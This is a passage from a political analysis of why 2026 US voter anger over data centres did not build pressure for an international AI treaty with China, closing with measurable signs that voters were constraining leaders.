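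International AI rules lack such allies. No governor or attorney general loses authority when a president declines to negotiate with China. Some diplomats might gain influence from a treaty, but they work for the president and can hardly campaign against him. AI companies with money to spend on elections have mostly fought over domestic rules.

### Why the pressure did not reach diplomacy

The main reason is that voters were angry about something an international agreement wouldn't fix. A shared standard for testing advanced models would not lower anyone's electricity bill or protect a rancher's water. Companies could satisfy many opponents by paying for their own power plants, but that would bring the United States no closer to an agreement with China. Even a complete ban on new data centres in Ohio could just send them to another state or country.

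Voters could also act on data centres directly. In Wilmington they needed only a majority of the town to stop a project. The United States has no binding national referendum on treaties, and voters can't get a treaty just by blocking something, because a president has to initiate it and another government has to agree.

Political responsibility was also clearer. Brown could point Ohioans to one man who had supported a specific tax break. No one politician can be blamed in the same way for the lack of an international AI agreement, and there is no site for a candidate to visit. Husted argued that decisions about data centres belonged mainly to local governments and residents. The officials most exposed to the backlash, such as mayors and governors, have no power to negotiate with China. Trump has that power, but he was not on the ballot in 2026 and can't run for president again.

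Domestic anger could still affect diplomacy indirectly. If voters forced Congress and the states to slow data centre construction, American companies would face limits that Chinese companies did not. A president might then want an agreement that slowed both. This is speculative, and the president could just as easily try to remove the American limits. But mutual restraint would be more attractive to an administration whose companies faced such limits than to one whose companies can build almost wherever they like.

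### How more attention could backfire

Parties can draw voters' attention to an issue by fighting over it, but the fight can also make a treaty harder to approve. Republicans already worry less than Democrats about the pace of AI and care more about competing with China. If Democrats made an AI treaty their cause, many Republicans might oppose it for that reason. A Democrat could then win an election on the issue and still lack the 67 Senate votes needed to approve the treaty. Campaigners who need a treaty rather than a domestic law have more reason to want support from candidates in both parties, even if agreement attracts less news coverage.

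An alarming event could also strengthen the case for racing. Political scientists call it a rally effect when the public unites behind a president during an international crisis. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created a space agency and spent more on science and missiles. If hackers used a Chinese AI model to shut down American hospitals, voters might likewise demand that American companies move faster. An accident at an American laboratory would better support the argument for restraint, though a president could still say that China would behave less responsibly. The public's reaction would depend largely on whether officials and campaigners had already persuaded people that the two countries shared the danger.

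Leaders can also respond to public concern with measures that look more useful than they are. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in 1964 that symbolic measures can reassure the public while organised interests keep the benefits they care about. Senate Republicans devoted one of their last votes before the midterms to Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, according to ABC News' *Republicans tee up bill on data centers* (2026). The bill would have required states only to consider standards for dividing electricity costs, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reports that Democrats dismissed it as little more than political messaging. Sivak and Merino's *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (2026) shows that Democrats also had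 an electoral motive for blocking the bill, since passing it would have given Republicans a victory just before the election.

Symbolic action is even easier in diplomacy, because few voters can tell a strong agreement from a weak one. A president could respond to an AI accident with a summit, a hotline and a promise to keep humans in control. These steps might help, particularly if officials used them to prepare firmer commitments. But they could also persuade voters that the government had dealt with the problem, just when campaigners had the best chance of getting inspections.

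### How to tell whether leaders are constrained

Researchers could look for three signs that voters had begun to constrain leaders on international AI rules:

| Sign | Data centres in 2026 | International AI rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates take distinct positions | Yes, until many Republicans changed sides | Trump opposed worldwide rules, but no prominent midterm candidate seems to have campaigned on a treaty |
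| Candidates lose votes over the issue | Probably some, though nobody has separated them from votes lost over prices and the war | No published measurement |
| Officials cite voters when explaining what they will accept | Yes | Little public sign of it |

Distinct positions should be the easiest to find. A candidate would have to say, for example, whether American companies should accept limits if China accepted the same ones and allowed inspections. A vague promise to lead the world on safe AI would not count, because almost any candidate could make it. The 2028 presidential primaries will be the first real opportunity, since presidents negotiate treaties and both parties will need a nominee.

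Lost votes are harder to measure. Exit polls would be weak evidence here, for the same reasons as with data centres. Researchers could instead interview the same voters before and after a president rejected an agreement, and check whether supporters of the agreement abandoned the president more often than similar voters who didn't care about it. They should also ask voters whether the decision mattered to them at all before asking how much.

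Officials have openly cited voters when discussing data centres. Republican Senator Roger Marshall said in July that he would support local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire". If an American negotiator told China that voters would not forgive the president for leaving without an agreement, that would suggest voters were constraining diplomacy in a similar way. But negotiators have reason to exaggerate what voters at home will accept, so private records would be more convincing. A campaign memo warning that opposition to a treaty was hurting a candidate, followed by a change in the candidate's position, would be better evidence than another poll showing majority support.
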